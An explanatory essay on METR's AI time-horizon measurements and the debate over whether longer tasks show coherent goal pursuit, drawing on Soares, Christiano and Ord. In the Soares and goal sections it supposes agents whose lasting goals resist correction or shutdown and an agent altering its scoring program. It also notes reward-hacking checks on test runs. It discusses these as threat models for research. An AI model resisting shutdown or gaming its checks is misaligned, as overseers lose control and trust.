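# AI time horizons as evidence of coherent goal pursuit

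## What a time horizon measures and what coherence means

A time horizon measures the longest tasks that an AI agent can complete with a stated reliability. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, taking many actions without a person choosing each one. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, set out the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR estimates that the best agents of 2023 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that the best agents of 2026 can complete half of those that take at least 16 hours.

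This growth matters for an older question about how AI systems could become dangerous. Many arguments for catastrophic risk assume a system that steadily pursues a goal. Such a system plans, works around obstacles, and resists people who try to switch it off because being switched off would leave its goal unmet. If AI systems do not behave this way, those arguments are much weaker, and the more likely harms resemble industrial accidents. Time horizons are the best-known measurement of what agents can do on long tasks, so they are an obvious place to look for evidence of steady goal pursuit. But an agent's time horizon could grow either because it keeps steering towards one outcome or merely because it makes fewer mistakes at each step.

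### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts from a collection of tasks. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions.

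METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that loses track of what it was doing should do badly at such work, which is the main reason to think that time horizons might be evidence about goal pursuit. However, the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how long an agent must keep track.

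METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of a single very slow attempt. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on a value from an expert. The professionals have no background in the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who already knew the code might need much less time.

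To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the loop in which it acts, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. METR then runs the model six independent times on each test task, within limits on computation and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, and re-score them where necessary.

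A time horizon of 16 hours describes the difficulty of the work, and an agent may have spent a small fraction of that time on it. How long the agent takes does not affect the measurement. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages. METR explicitly says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

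The last step is to fit a curve. For each agent, METR fits a logistic regression that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time of a task, t:

logit p = a − b log₂(t)

The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It equals zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number a sets the agent's overall capability, and b sets how much the log-odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. The agent's success curve plots the fitted probabilities against human time. The 50% time horizon, or T50, is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and T80 is the human time at which it crosses 80%. METR's tasks fall into 79 families. Agents tend to succeed or fail together on tasks in the same family, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

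Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks. Their success curve gives an agent's average probability of success on tasks from that distribution that take humans time t, and the time horizon at level q is the value of t at which the curve equals q. The same agent would have a different time horizon on a different distribution, so the time horizon is not a property of the agent alone.

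### A worked example

For example, METR estimated in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes. The logit of 50% is 0, and the logit of 80% is ln 4, or about 1.39. Human time doubles about 1.98 times between 15 and 59 minutes, so the slope b is 1.39 divided by 1.98, or about 0.70.

A slope of 0.70 is very close to ln 2, so every doubling of human time halves the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 in the agent's favour at 15 minutes, about 2 to 1 at half an hour, 1 to 1 at an hour, and 1 to 2 at two hours. At four hours they are roughly 1 to 4, a predicted success rate of about 20%.

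Other agents have flatter curves. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its T50 was 4 hours 49 minutes and its T80 was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The same arithmetic gives a slope of about 0.41. Between the two models, T50 grew nearly fivefold while T80 did not quite double.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the 50% threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that the central problem with generative AI is reliability, which a chart of 50% success does not address. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and would be sensitive to a few broken tasks.

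The two fitted curves above support METR's point about the practical difficulty. Extended to 99%, the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 38 seconds, and the curve for the newer Opus 4.5 gives about 7 seconds. It is hard to believe that the newer model was less reliable on half-minute tasks. The middle of the data mostly determines the shape of a two-parameter curve, so estimates at its ends are not very trustworthy. But Marcus's complaint still holds, because nobody can use a curve of this kind to estimate performance at high reliability.

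### The growth record

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026, when it moved to the 228-task collection. The first five rows below come from those estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last row is METR's May 2026 estimate.

| Model | Date | T50 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
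| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
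| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 (listed) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The usual summary of such a series is its doubling time. METR estimated this at 196 days (about seven months) over the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

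Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. On the old collection of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new collection lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR says the estimates probably shifted because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new collection also has only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them.

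In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that discourages a fitted curve from becoming too steep. The correction changed estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. METR first listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, then at about 12 hours after the correction. The table's January values predate the correction, so those for the more recent models are probably somewhat too high.

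METR reported a more serious limit in May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough long tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the task collection as nearly saturated. Marcus pointed out that the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure time horizons at 80% or 95% success. These stricter thresholds do postpone the problem, but they provide no evidence about tasks longer than those in the collection.

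The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time could change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data cannot rule out.

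Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further METR update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, and the article gives the earlier chart's doubling time as four months. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

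Results from ordinary work also show how much a time horizon depends on the tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 the rate was 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% for tasks that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Those rates would put a T50 for that work at a few hours at most. That is far below 16 hours, though the numbers are not strictly comparable because OpenAI did not use METR's method. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference and serving stacks, the software that runs finished models for users.

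### Survival curves, hazard rates and half-lives

Much of the argument about what time horizons mean uses terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. A survival curve shows the share of a group that has not yet failed at each point in time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short stretch of time, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the surviving share halves in a fixed amount of time, called the half-life.

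Suppose 1,000 runs of an agent begin a long task and 500 fail in the first hour. If the hazard rate is constant, half of the remaining runs fail in each later hour, leaving 250 after two hours, 125 after three and about 63 after four. The half-life is one hour, and the hazard rate is about 1.2% per minute.

Now suppose that 500 runs fail in the first hour as before, but only 167 fail in the second, 83 in the third and 50 in the fourth. After four hours 200 runs survive, three times as many as before. A run has a 50% chance of failing in the first hour, but a run that reaches the fourth hour has a 20% chance of failing during it. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so no single half-life describes the group.

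The figures in this second case almost exactly match the fitted success curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a T50 of about an hour and a 20% success rate at four hours. There are two problems with concluding from this that the model became less likely to fail the longer it worked.

METR records whether each run passed at the end, not when it failed, and its one-hour and four-hour tasks are different tasks. Treating the success curve as a survival curve therefore assumes that a four-hour task resembles a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. Some work may be like that, but a four-hour task may also be harder from the first minute, or contain a single difficult step that determines whether the run passes.

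The other obstacle is the formula. A logistic curve in the logarithm of time, read as a survival curve, always has a hazard rate that falls at long durations, whatever the values of a and b. METR chose the formula because it is a standard way to relate success to difficulty, and fitting it to any data produces this falling rate. The fitted curve alone therefore cannot show whether the risk of failure really changes during a task. This matters a great deal here because an agent that notices and repairs its own errors should fail in a different pattern from one that makes errors at random or gradually loses track of the task.

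### Three senses of coherence

"Coherence" has at least three meanings in discussions of AI agents, and people who disagree about whether agents are coherent sometimes have different properties in mind.

Goal coherence means steering towards one outcome throughout a task, including after obstacles. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a program run faster without changing its output. Three hours in, a change the agent relied on turns out to corrupt the results. A goal-coherent agent repairs the change or looks for speed elsewhere. A less coherent agent might start tidying unrelated code, or declare the work finished because most of the tests pass. Goal coherence comes in degrees, and it is easiest to judge when the original plan fails or an easier, different outcome becomes available. An agent that steadily pursued an outcome the user had not asked for would be just as goal-coherent, which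 is what worries people about dangerous AI.

In decision theory, coherence means having consistent preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is incoherent, because a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and leave it with the option it started with and less money every time round the cycle. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a short list of consistency conditions, it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

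An agent can have consistent preferences without goal coherence, or the reverse. For example, an agent's preferences about what it does in the next minute may be perfectly consistent even if it has no concern for any lasting outcome. Someone who works for ten years towards a medical degree may still have circular preferences about ice cream. Time horizons provide little evidence about preference consistency, since METR never offers agents the kind of choices that would test it.

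The remaining meaning of coherence is consistency between repeated runs, or whether an agent does the same thing or gets the same result when it attempts one task several times. One measure, repeated-run agreement, compares how often two runs on one task both succeed with how often a single run succeeds. Another, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. Researchers often offer such measurements as evidence about goal coherence, partly because they are much easier to obtain. They require only a scoring program and enough computing time, whereas measuring goal coherence requires someone to work out what an agent was steering towards.

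GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's old task collection. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate was 50%, and two runs on the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on every run would succeed on both only 25% of the time, so GPT-5 was highly consistent by this measure.

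This does not show that GPT-5 held firmly to its goals. The tasks may have differed in ways that the time humans take does not capture, so that the model had the necessary knowledge for some but not others. A program that follows a fixed script and stops at the first unexpected message gives the same result on every run without pursuing any goal. A strongly goal-directed agent, on the other hand, may take quite different routes on two runs and fail one through bad luck, even though it is trying to reach the same outcome in both.

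## The view that long-task success shows goal pursuit

Some AI safety researchers think that no system can be good at long tasks without steadily pursuing goals. If they are right, the growth of time horizons from minutes to many hours is direct evidence that agents have become more goal-coherent. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued for this view in November 2023. METR later estimated that the first version of GPT-4, then eight months old, had a time horizon of three and a half minutes.

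People worried about AI risk had long warned about systems that act as agents with goals of their own. Language models then proved useful without seeming to want much, and critics asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares replied that language models were also poor at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects or a series of novels in which early events foreshadow later ones. He claimed that the lack of wants and the lack of long-task ability were more or less the same fact, and he expected both to disappear together.

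### Soares's argument

Soares uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, to describe what a system does, and makes no claim about what it feels or how it works inside. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. His example, adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would make sense to talk about its goals, even without knowing how it worked. Wanting in this sense is almost the same as goal coherence.

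The argument has three premises:

1. Long tasks in the real world throw up obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To finish such tasks reliably, a system has to find a way past each obstacle and then turn back towards its target.
3. Reliably turning back towards a target despite obstacles is what it means to want an outcome, in the behaviourist sense.

On this view, a system that reliably finishes long real-world tasks wants outcomes. Soares considered this almost a tautology. He wrote that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI systems began to succeed at long tasks without showing more wants.

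The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A system that switched to a new target after every setback would rarely reach its original one. Soares argues that a system could not avoid this by planning for every obstacle in advance, because the world is too large and chaotic. In biological research, for example, a programme of 20 experiments with two possible results each has more than a million possible sequences of results, and a complete plan would need instructions for all of them. A surprising result may also force a researcher to rethink the whole problem, so the plan would have to contain that rethinking for a huge number of results that never occur. It takes far less work to run a reasoner that looks at the actual results and decides what to do next. Soares therefore thinks that anyone who asks for a complete plan will get either no usable plan or one that includes running such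 a reasoner.

Soares also uses humans as an example. People want good meals and the admiration of their friends, and they keep finding new ways to get them when circumstances change, such as when hunters have wiped out a prey animal. He thinks it is no accident that evolution produced creatures that work this way. This gives the premise some support, but humans are a single case and, unlike AI models, were not built to follow written instructions.

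On this account, wanting comes in degrees. Soares grants that a chess program already wants checkmate in a narrow sense, because it wins whatever moves its opponent makes. He expects systems to steer the world towards particular outcomes more consistently as their success depends more on revising long plans.

Soares also claims, while admitting he gives even less argument for it, that the outcome a system wants need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Early humans wanted food, warmth and friends, which in their environment led to many surviving descendants. Until humans invented birth control, an alien observer might have concluded that they were trying to maximise their descendants. An AI system might likewise pursue a mix of things that happened to accompany success in training. If it had also become very good at getting past obstacles, an attempt to switch it off would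 be another obstacle. This claim is the part of the argument that matters most for catastrophic risk, and it does not follow from the three premises.

One commenter doubted that the alien would have been fooled for long, because the Kahun Papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE, contains contraceptive recipes. If a careful observer at that time could have seen what humans were and were not aiming at, careful testing might also reveal an AI system's aims before it becomes very capable.

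### How rising horizons become evidence

The argument applies to time horizons only if tasks that take humans longer contain more obstacles. Suppose a task has one serious obstacle per hour of human time, and an agent has the same probability of getting past each one. An agent with a T50 of one hour gets past half of the obstacles it meets. An agent with a T50 of 16 hours gets past 16 in a row half of the time, which requires a success rate of about 96% on each. On these assumptions, the growth in time horizons since early 2025 reflects a large improvement in agents' ability to return to their target after a setback.

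However, the calculation does not depend on what the obstacles are, so an agent that made fewer mistakes of its own would produce the same numbers. Benchmark tasks may also contain few of the surprises that Soares had in mind.

Some readers treat METR's work as a measure of coherence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reported that as tasks get harder and models reason for longer, inconsistency accounts for a growing share of their errors. One commenter found their premise ridiculous because the AI industry was so eager to improve on METR's benchmark, which the commenter described as a test of the ability to "maintain coherence over longer spans of time". The commenter and the researchers were partly discussing different properties, since Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, which concerns variation between runs.

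In the discussion that followed, the commenter gave a more careful version of the argument. A system could become very capable in many fields without becoming more coherent if its training never taught it to break new problems down into ones it could already solve, but then it could not solve new problems. To reach a solution through a long chain of inferences, a system has to stay coherent throughout, and developers are trying to build systems that can do this. In this version, the system needs coherence even when nothing in the outside world goes wrong.

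Another commenter took the link more literally. Anthropic had claimed that one of its Claude Sonnet models could remain coherent for more than 30 hours, and the commenter thought that a much shorter METR time horizon would show that the company was untrustworthy. Someone replied that a model could work indefinitely without losing track and still have a T50 of only ten minutes, because it was not clever enough for harder problems. The reply fits METR's own account (METR, 2026), in which one of the original paper's main authors describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour.

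The reply does not refute the whole argument. If long tasks require an agent to keep to a goal, an agent with a T50 of 16 hours must be able to do so at least well enough to finish half of the tasks of that length. But time horizons could grow without agents becoming more coherent. Agents may have been able to keep to a goal all along and had short time horizons because they lacked the skill to solve the problems.

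### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, agreed that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things, but he thought Soares had overstated the connection between wanting things and doing long tasks.

Suppose a system is good at finding the best action for achieving some outcome X. Christiano asks what happens when someone asks it how to achieve a different outcome, Y. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which consequences, and there is no reason to say that it wants X. For instance, a delivery company might ask a system how to shorten its delivery times and later how to save fuel even if deliveries take longer. A system that gave excellent advice on both would not be attached to fast deliveries.

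The same skill can be enough to complete a long task. After every setback, a scaffold can prompt the model again for the action that would now best lead to X. The agent then keeps working towards X, although the model would start working towards Y as soon as the prompt asked for that instead. Soares's point that complete plans are impossible does not refute this, because the model receives each new result before it chooses the next action.

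Christiano pointed out that language models in 2023 could already, to some extent, propose ways to achieve a given outcome and ways around obstacles that appeared. If this counts as wanting, it is unclear what Soares meant when he said that language models did not seem to want much. If it does not, success at long tasks is not enough to establish wanting.

Christiano accused Soares of moving between two meanings of "want". A system may want X only in the sense that it adapts its strategy to obstacles when someone asks it for X. Its operator can then change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for catastrophic risk need a stronger kind of want, one that people cannot control or reliably test for. Success at long tasks may establish the weaker kind almost by definition, but Christiano saw no argument that it implies the stronger kind.

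Christiano also asked what evidence would count against Soares's view. In 2023 Soares could say that AI systems lacked wants because they could not yet do long tasks. That explanation weakens as agents complete longer tasks, so the view should lose credibility if strong wants still do not appear. Christiano asked for an example of a task that AI systems could not do until they wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had sped up research and development tenfold. He was unimpressed by the example of foreshadowing, since a writer can decide how a story ends and then add the hints.

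In answer, another participant recalled a test that Soares had proposed in reply to a similar request: train a model only on data up to 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it arrives at certain later ideas by itself. The participant thought that tests like this would be decent or even good measures of a model's ability to plan, though they seem to test original thinking more than persistence. A different participant did not expect an AI system to trade reliably on its own behalf, rather than for a person or a company, until it clearly had goals. That is probably true, but trading on one's own behalf already requires having something to gain, so the example does little to connect goals with long tasks.

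Christiano argued instead that a system that earns high reward in training across many situations is likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly accompanies it. He expected this tendency to grow as models become more competent, and gave long tasks no special role. On his account, a rising time horizon matters as one sign of general competence, and researchers can look for unwanted goals in every new model, however long the tasks it can complete.

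### Assigned goals and persisting goals

Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between pursuing an assigned goal, which changes with the system's instructions, and having a goal that stays the same across tasks, whatever the instructions are.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program faster on Monday, and to make another program easier to read on Tuesday, even if that slows it down. An agent with only assigned goals works around obstacles on both days and does not speed up Tuesday's program. An agent with a persistent goal of getting high scores might also do well on both days. If it could alter the scoring program, however, it might do so on both days and leave the real work undone, which would distinguish it from the first agent.

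A participant who defended Soares replied to Christiano that a system that wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something. Soares had claimed that long-task ability goes together with wanting, not that the wanting is hidden or uncontrollable. The defender treated whether people can see and control the want as a separate question, to take up once everyone had accepted the first point. The defender thought that language models already wanted things to some degree, particularly inside a scaffold, and that later systems would do so more strongly.

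This makes Soares's claim much easier to accept but also much weaker. One critic replied that it would then be simpler to show people examples of agents achieving goals, and to warn that more competent agents would be frightening if their goals conflicted with human ones. The defender said they usually made the case in almost exactly that way. The two now mostly agreed about what agents could do, but they still disagreed about whether future agents' goals would stay visible and under human control.

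The same critic described how a system might complete a very long project without any part of it aiming at the final result. In the critic's example, an agent works on a six-month project, and a person regularly reviews an hour of its actions and rates how useful they look for the project. Training on these ratings could produce an agent that tries to choose actions a reviewer would approve of. The reviewer would supply the long-term aim, much as a manager does for an employee who thinks only about the next assignment. The critic acknowledged that such an agent might be less effective than one trained on final results, although training on the results of very long tasks is expensive.

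Someone objected that companies work because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. Employees do want things, but they can want to please a manager this week without caring whether the project succeeds next year, which was the critic's point.

The critic's reassurance depended on how agents were built in 2023. People wrote the prompts and built the scaffolds, and they could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. The critic said that this advantage would disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, rather than from imitating people or from human engineering. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the reassurance is weaker now.

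The goal may also belong to the combination of model and scaffold. One participant compared a language model to a calculator, which turns inputs into outputs and has no preferences about the outside world. An engineer can still build a calculator into a larger system that steers towards some outcome. Similarly, a model that would help with X or Y equally readily may have no goal of its own, even though an agent made from that model, a prompt and a loop pursues X. The agent could still do harm, because it takes the actions. But people can read and change a goal in the prompt much more easily than one that training has put into the model.

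METR gives each model a scaffold before testing it, so a time horizon measures the model and scaffold together. A long time horizon might show that an agent pursues the goal of its task, but it cannot show whether the model would have any goal without the prompt.

Human goals are a mixture of these types. One commenter observed that people want food and warmth all their lives, while many of their other wants come and go with no effort to preserve them. The commenter compared these passing wants to an apple pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they are not. Another replied that the owners probably want money and status, and that those wants do persist. Two AI agents with the same time horizon could differ in this way. One, like the business, might take up and drop assigned goals without having any lasting goal. The other, like the owners, might complete them because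 doing so serves a lasting goal, such as the reward that Christiano described.

### The prediction that long tasks will not require persisting goals

One sceptic in the discussion predicted that AI systems would be able to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without goal-directedness that carries over from one situation to another. The sceptic expected most agency in practice to come from scaffolds that explicitly prompt a model to plan, criticise its plan, act and review the results.

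The sceptic also estimated a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems would be able to write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If so, the sceptic saw an 85% chance that systems basically as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it.

Others objected that the sceptic had given a detailed test of writing ability but no test of whether a system was tool-like, which was the point in dispute. One thought researchers needed many more scientific insights before they could define the difference. The sceptic answered that a bet needs only judges, and suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Such a poll could track how researchers' impressions changed, but it would be weak evidence about goals, because a system's manner can strongly influence those impressions.

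A better test would give one agent many unrelated assignments, including some with opposite aims, and put obstacles in the way of each. Some assignments would also need to let the agent gain something, such as a higher score or more computing power, by neglecting the task, because otherwise an agent with a persisting goal might have no reason to depart from its instructions. The prediction would hold if the agent overcame the obstacles, dropped each goal when its user changed or cancelled the assignment, and pursued no unassigned goal across the assignments. It would fail if agents with long time horizons regularly gave up their assigned goals for the same unassigned one.

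Time horizons provide only part of the evidence on whether agents coherently pursue goals. Recent agents complete many kinds of long tasks when instructed to, which suggests that their success does not depend on attachment to one kind of outcome. METR's scores do not measure whether agents succeed because of some further goal, and finding out requires direct tests of what they pursue.

### How well the premises hold

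The premise about unforeseen obstacles is more plausible for some long tasks than for others. One commenter accepted it for planning, where events keep disrupting the plan, but was unsure about design work. An engineer may spend weeks on a design without anything unexpected happening in the outside world. The work itself will still produce surprises, such as a calculation that rules out the preferred design, but these may be fewer and easier to deal with.

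A little direct evidence supports the premise that long tasks require reorienting. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie robust performance on long tasks. The researchers designed simple, automatically generated tests of these abilities and compared agents' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench results at 0.95, and scores on three other tests correlated at above 0.8.

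With a correlation of 0.95, a straight-line fit to one score accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. Soares's argument predicts a strong relationship. But more capable models tend to do better on nearly every test, so general ability could explain the whole pattern. Comparing models of similar general ability that differ in how well they adapt would be more informative. The researchers also describe their results as preliminary.

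Reorienting is also possible without any broad ability to pursue goals. One commenter asked what lesson people should draw from language models but not from autopilots, which have flown aircraft for longer periods and in more varied conditions. An autopilot may spend ten hours correcting its course after gusts of wind, but it deals only with disturbances its designers anticipated. An agent debugging unfamiliar software has to deal with problems that nobody listed in advance. Soares's argument therefore depends more on the variety of obstacles than on the number of hours.

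His definition of wanting has a similar limitation. A chess program steers towards checkmate against any legal move but, as a critic noted, does nothing to stop someone who turns over the board. Saying that a system wants an outcome is therefore incomplete without saying which obstacles it can overcome. An agent that works around broken code and missing files has shown a want in relation to those obstacles, but not that it would work around a person who tried to stop it.

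The definition also requires evidence from varied conditions. Another commenter pointed out that any single sequence of behaviour fits some utility function, so one sequence cannot establish what a system was aiming at. Soares avoids this problem by asking whether a system reaches the same outcome from many starting points. METR runs each agent six times on a task, but it does not systematically change the starting point or add obstacles between runs.

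The 50% threshold further limits the evidence. A system that achieves an outcome with probability p must cope with all possible events except a set with a combined probability of at most 1 − p. At the 50% level normally used for time horizons, it can fail in half of all cases, compared with one in a hundred at 99%. An agent that fails that often is some way from the stubborn pursuit of a target that Soares described.

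The definitional version of his claim survives these objections. An agent that reliably completes tasks full of varied surprises does pursue the outcomes of those tasks in the behaviourist sense, and rising time horizons are evidence of this to the extent that the tasks contain such surprises. The predictive version is that as agents' time horizons grow, they will acquire goals that persist across tasks and resist correction. Growth in time horizons provides little evidence for or against this. Agents that pursued only their assigned goals could produce the same growth, and an agent with a lasting goal of its own might complete its assignments equally well whenever doing so served that goal.

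## The view that longer horizons only show fewer errors per step

A simpler explanation of growing time horizons, which doesn't involve goals, is that agents make fewer mistakes per step. Long tasks have more steps than short ones, and a mistake at any step can ruin the whole task, so agents that make fewer mistakes per step will complete longer tasks. If this is why time horizons have grown from minutes to hours, the growth is no reason to think that agents hold to a goal more firmly than they used to.

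### How errors compound

Take a task with n steps. The agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, its per-step accuracy. Each step is independent of the others, and a single error fails the task. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and the chance of completing the whole task is

success = pⁿ

To find the longest task that the agent completes at some success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives

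n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a per-step accuracy (p) of 99%, the agent completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. With 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. For 80% success, the lengths are about 22 and 223 steps. When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is very close to −e, so the length at 50% success is about 0.69 / e. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the tasks the agent can complete.

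*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. To complete a task half of the time, an agent needs a per-step accuracy of 50% if the task has one step and about 71% if it has two. To go from 128 steps to 256, its accuracy only has to rise from 99.46% to 99.73%. A chart of single-step accuracy would look almost flat by then, although the length of the tasks it could complete was still doubling.

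The formula holds only if accuracy stays constant during the task and the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made both assumptions for illustration and did not believe either was exactly true. In their own experiments, accuracy fell as the task went on.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's data in May 2025. METR does not divide its tasks into steps, so Ord used minutes of human time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which means a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's probability of success on a task of human time t is then

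success = 2^(−t / T50)

and the 50% time horizon, T50, is the agent's half-life. Each further T50 of human time halves the chance of success.

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, because the agent faces the same risk of failure twice. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task just by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

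The model doesn't require identifying a task's real steps. A 60-minute task carries the same total risk whether it is divided into six ten-minute steps or into one 20-minute step followed by forty one-minute steps.

Ord fitted exponential curves of this kind to METR's results for six agents on the old set of 170 tasks. They fit better than METR's logistic curves for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall. An exponential curve has one free parameter and METR's has two, so Ord considered the exponential the more plausible starting point. He did not run a formal statistical comparison, and he called the evidence merely suggestive.

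The model can be checked because, under a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate s is ln(s) / ln(0.5) times T50, whatever the agent's half-life. The table gives these ratios and applies them to an agent with a T50 of 16 hours. The last column gives Ord's rough estimates of how long after T50 each horizon reaches a given length, if horizons double every seven months.

| Horizon | Ratio to T50 | Length if T50 is 16 hours | Delay behind T50 |
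|---|---|---|---|
| T80 | 0.32 | about 5 hours 9 minutes | about 1 year |
| T90 | about 1/7 | about 2 hours 26 minutes | about 2 years |
| T99 | about 1/70 | about 14 minutes | about 4 years |
| T99.9 | about 1/700 | about 83 seconds | about 6 years |

Ord's paper misprints the last ratio as 1/70. The web version, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), has the correct figure.

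METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a ratio of 0.25. The constant-hazard model predicts 0.32, which would mean a T80 of 19 minutes instead of 15. Ord thought this was close enough, given how noisy the measurements are.

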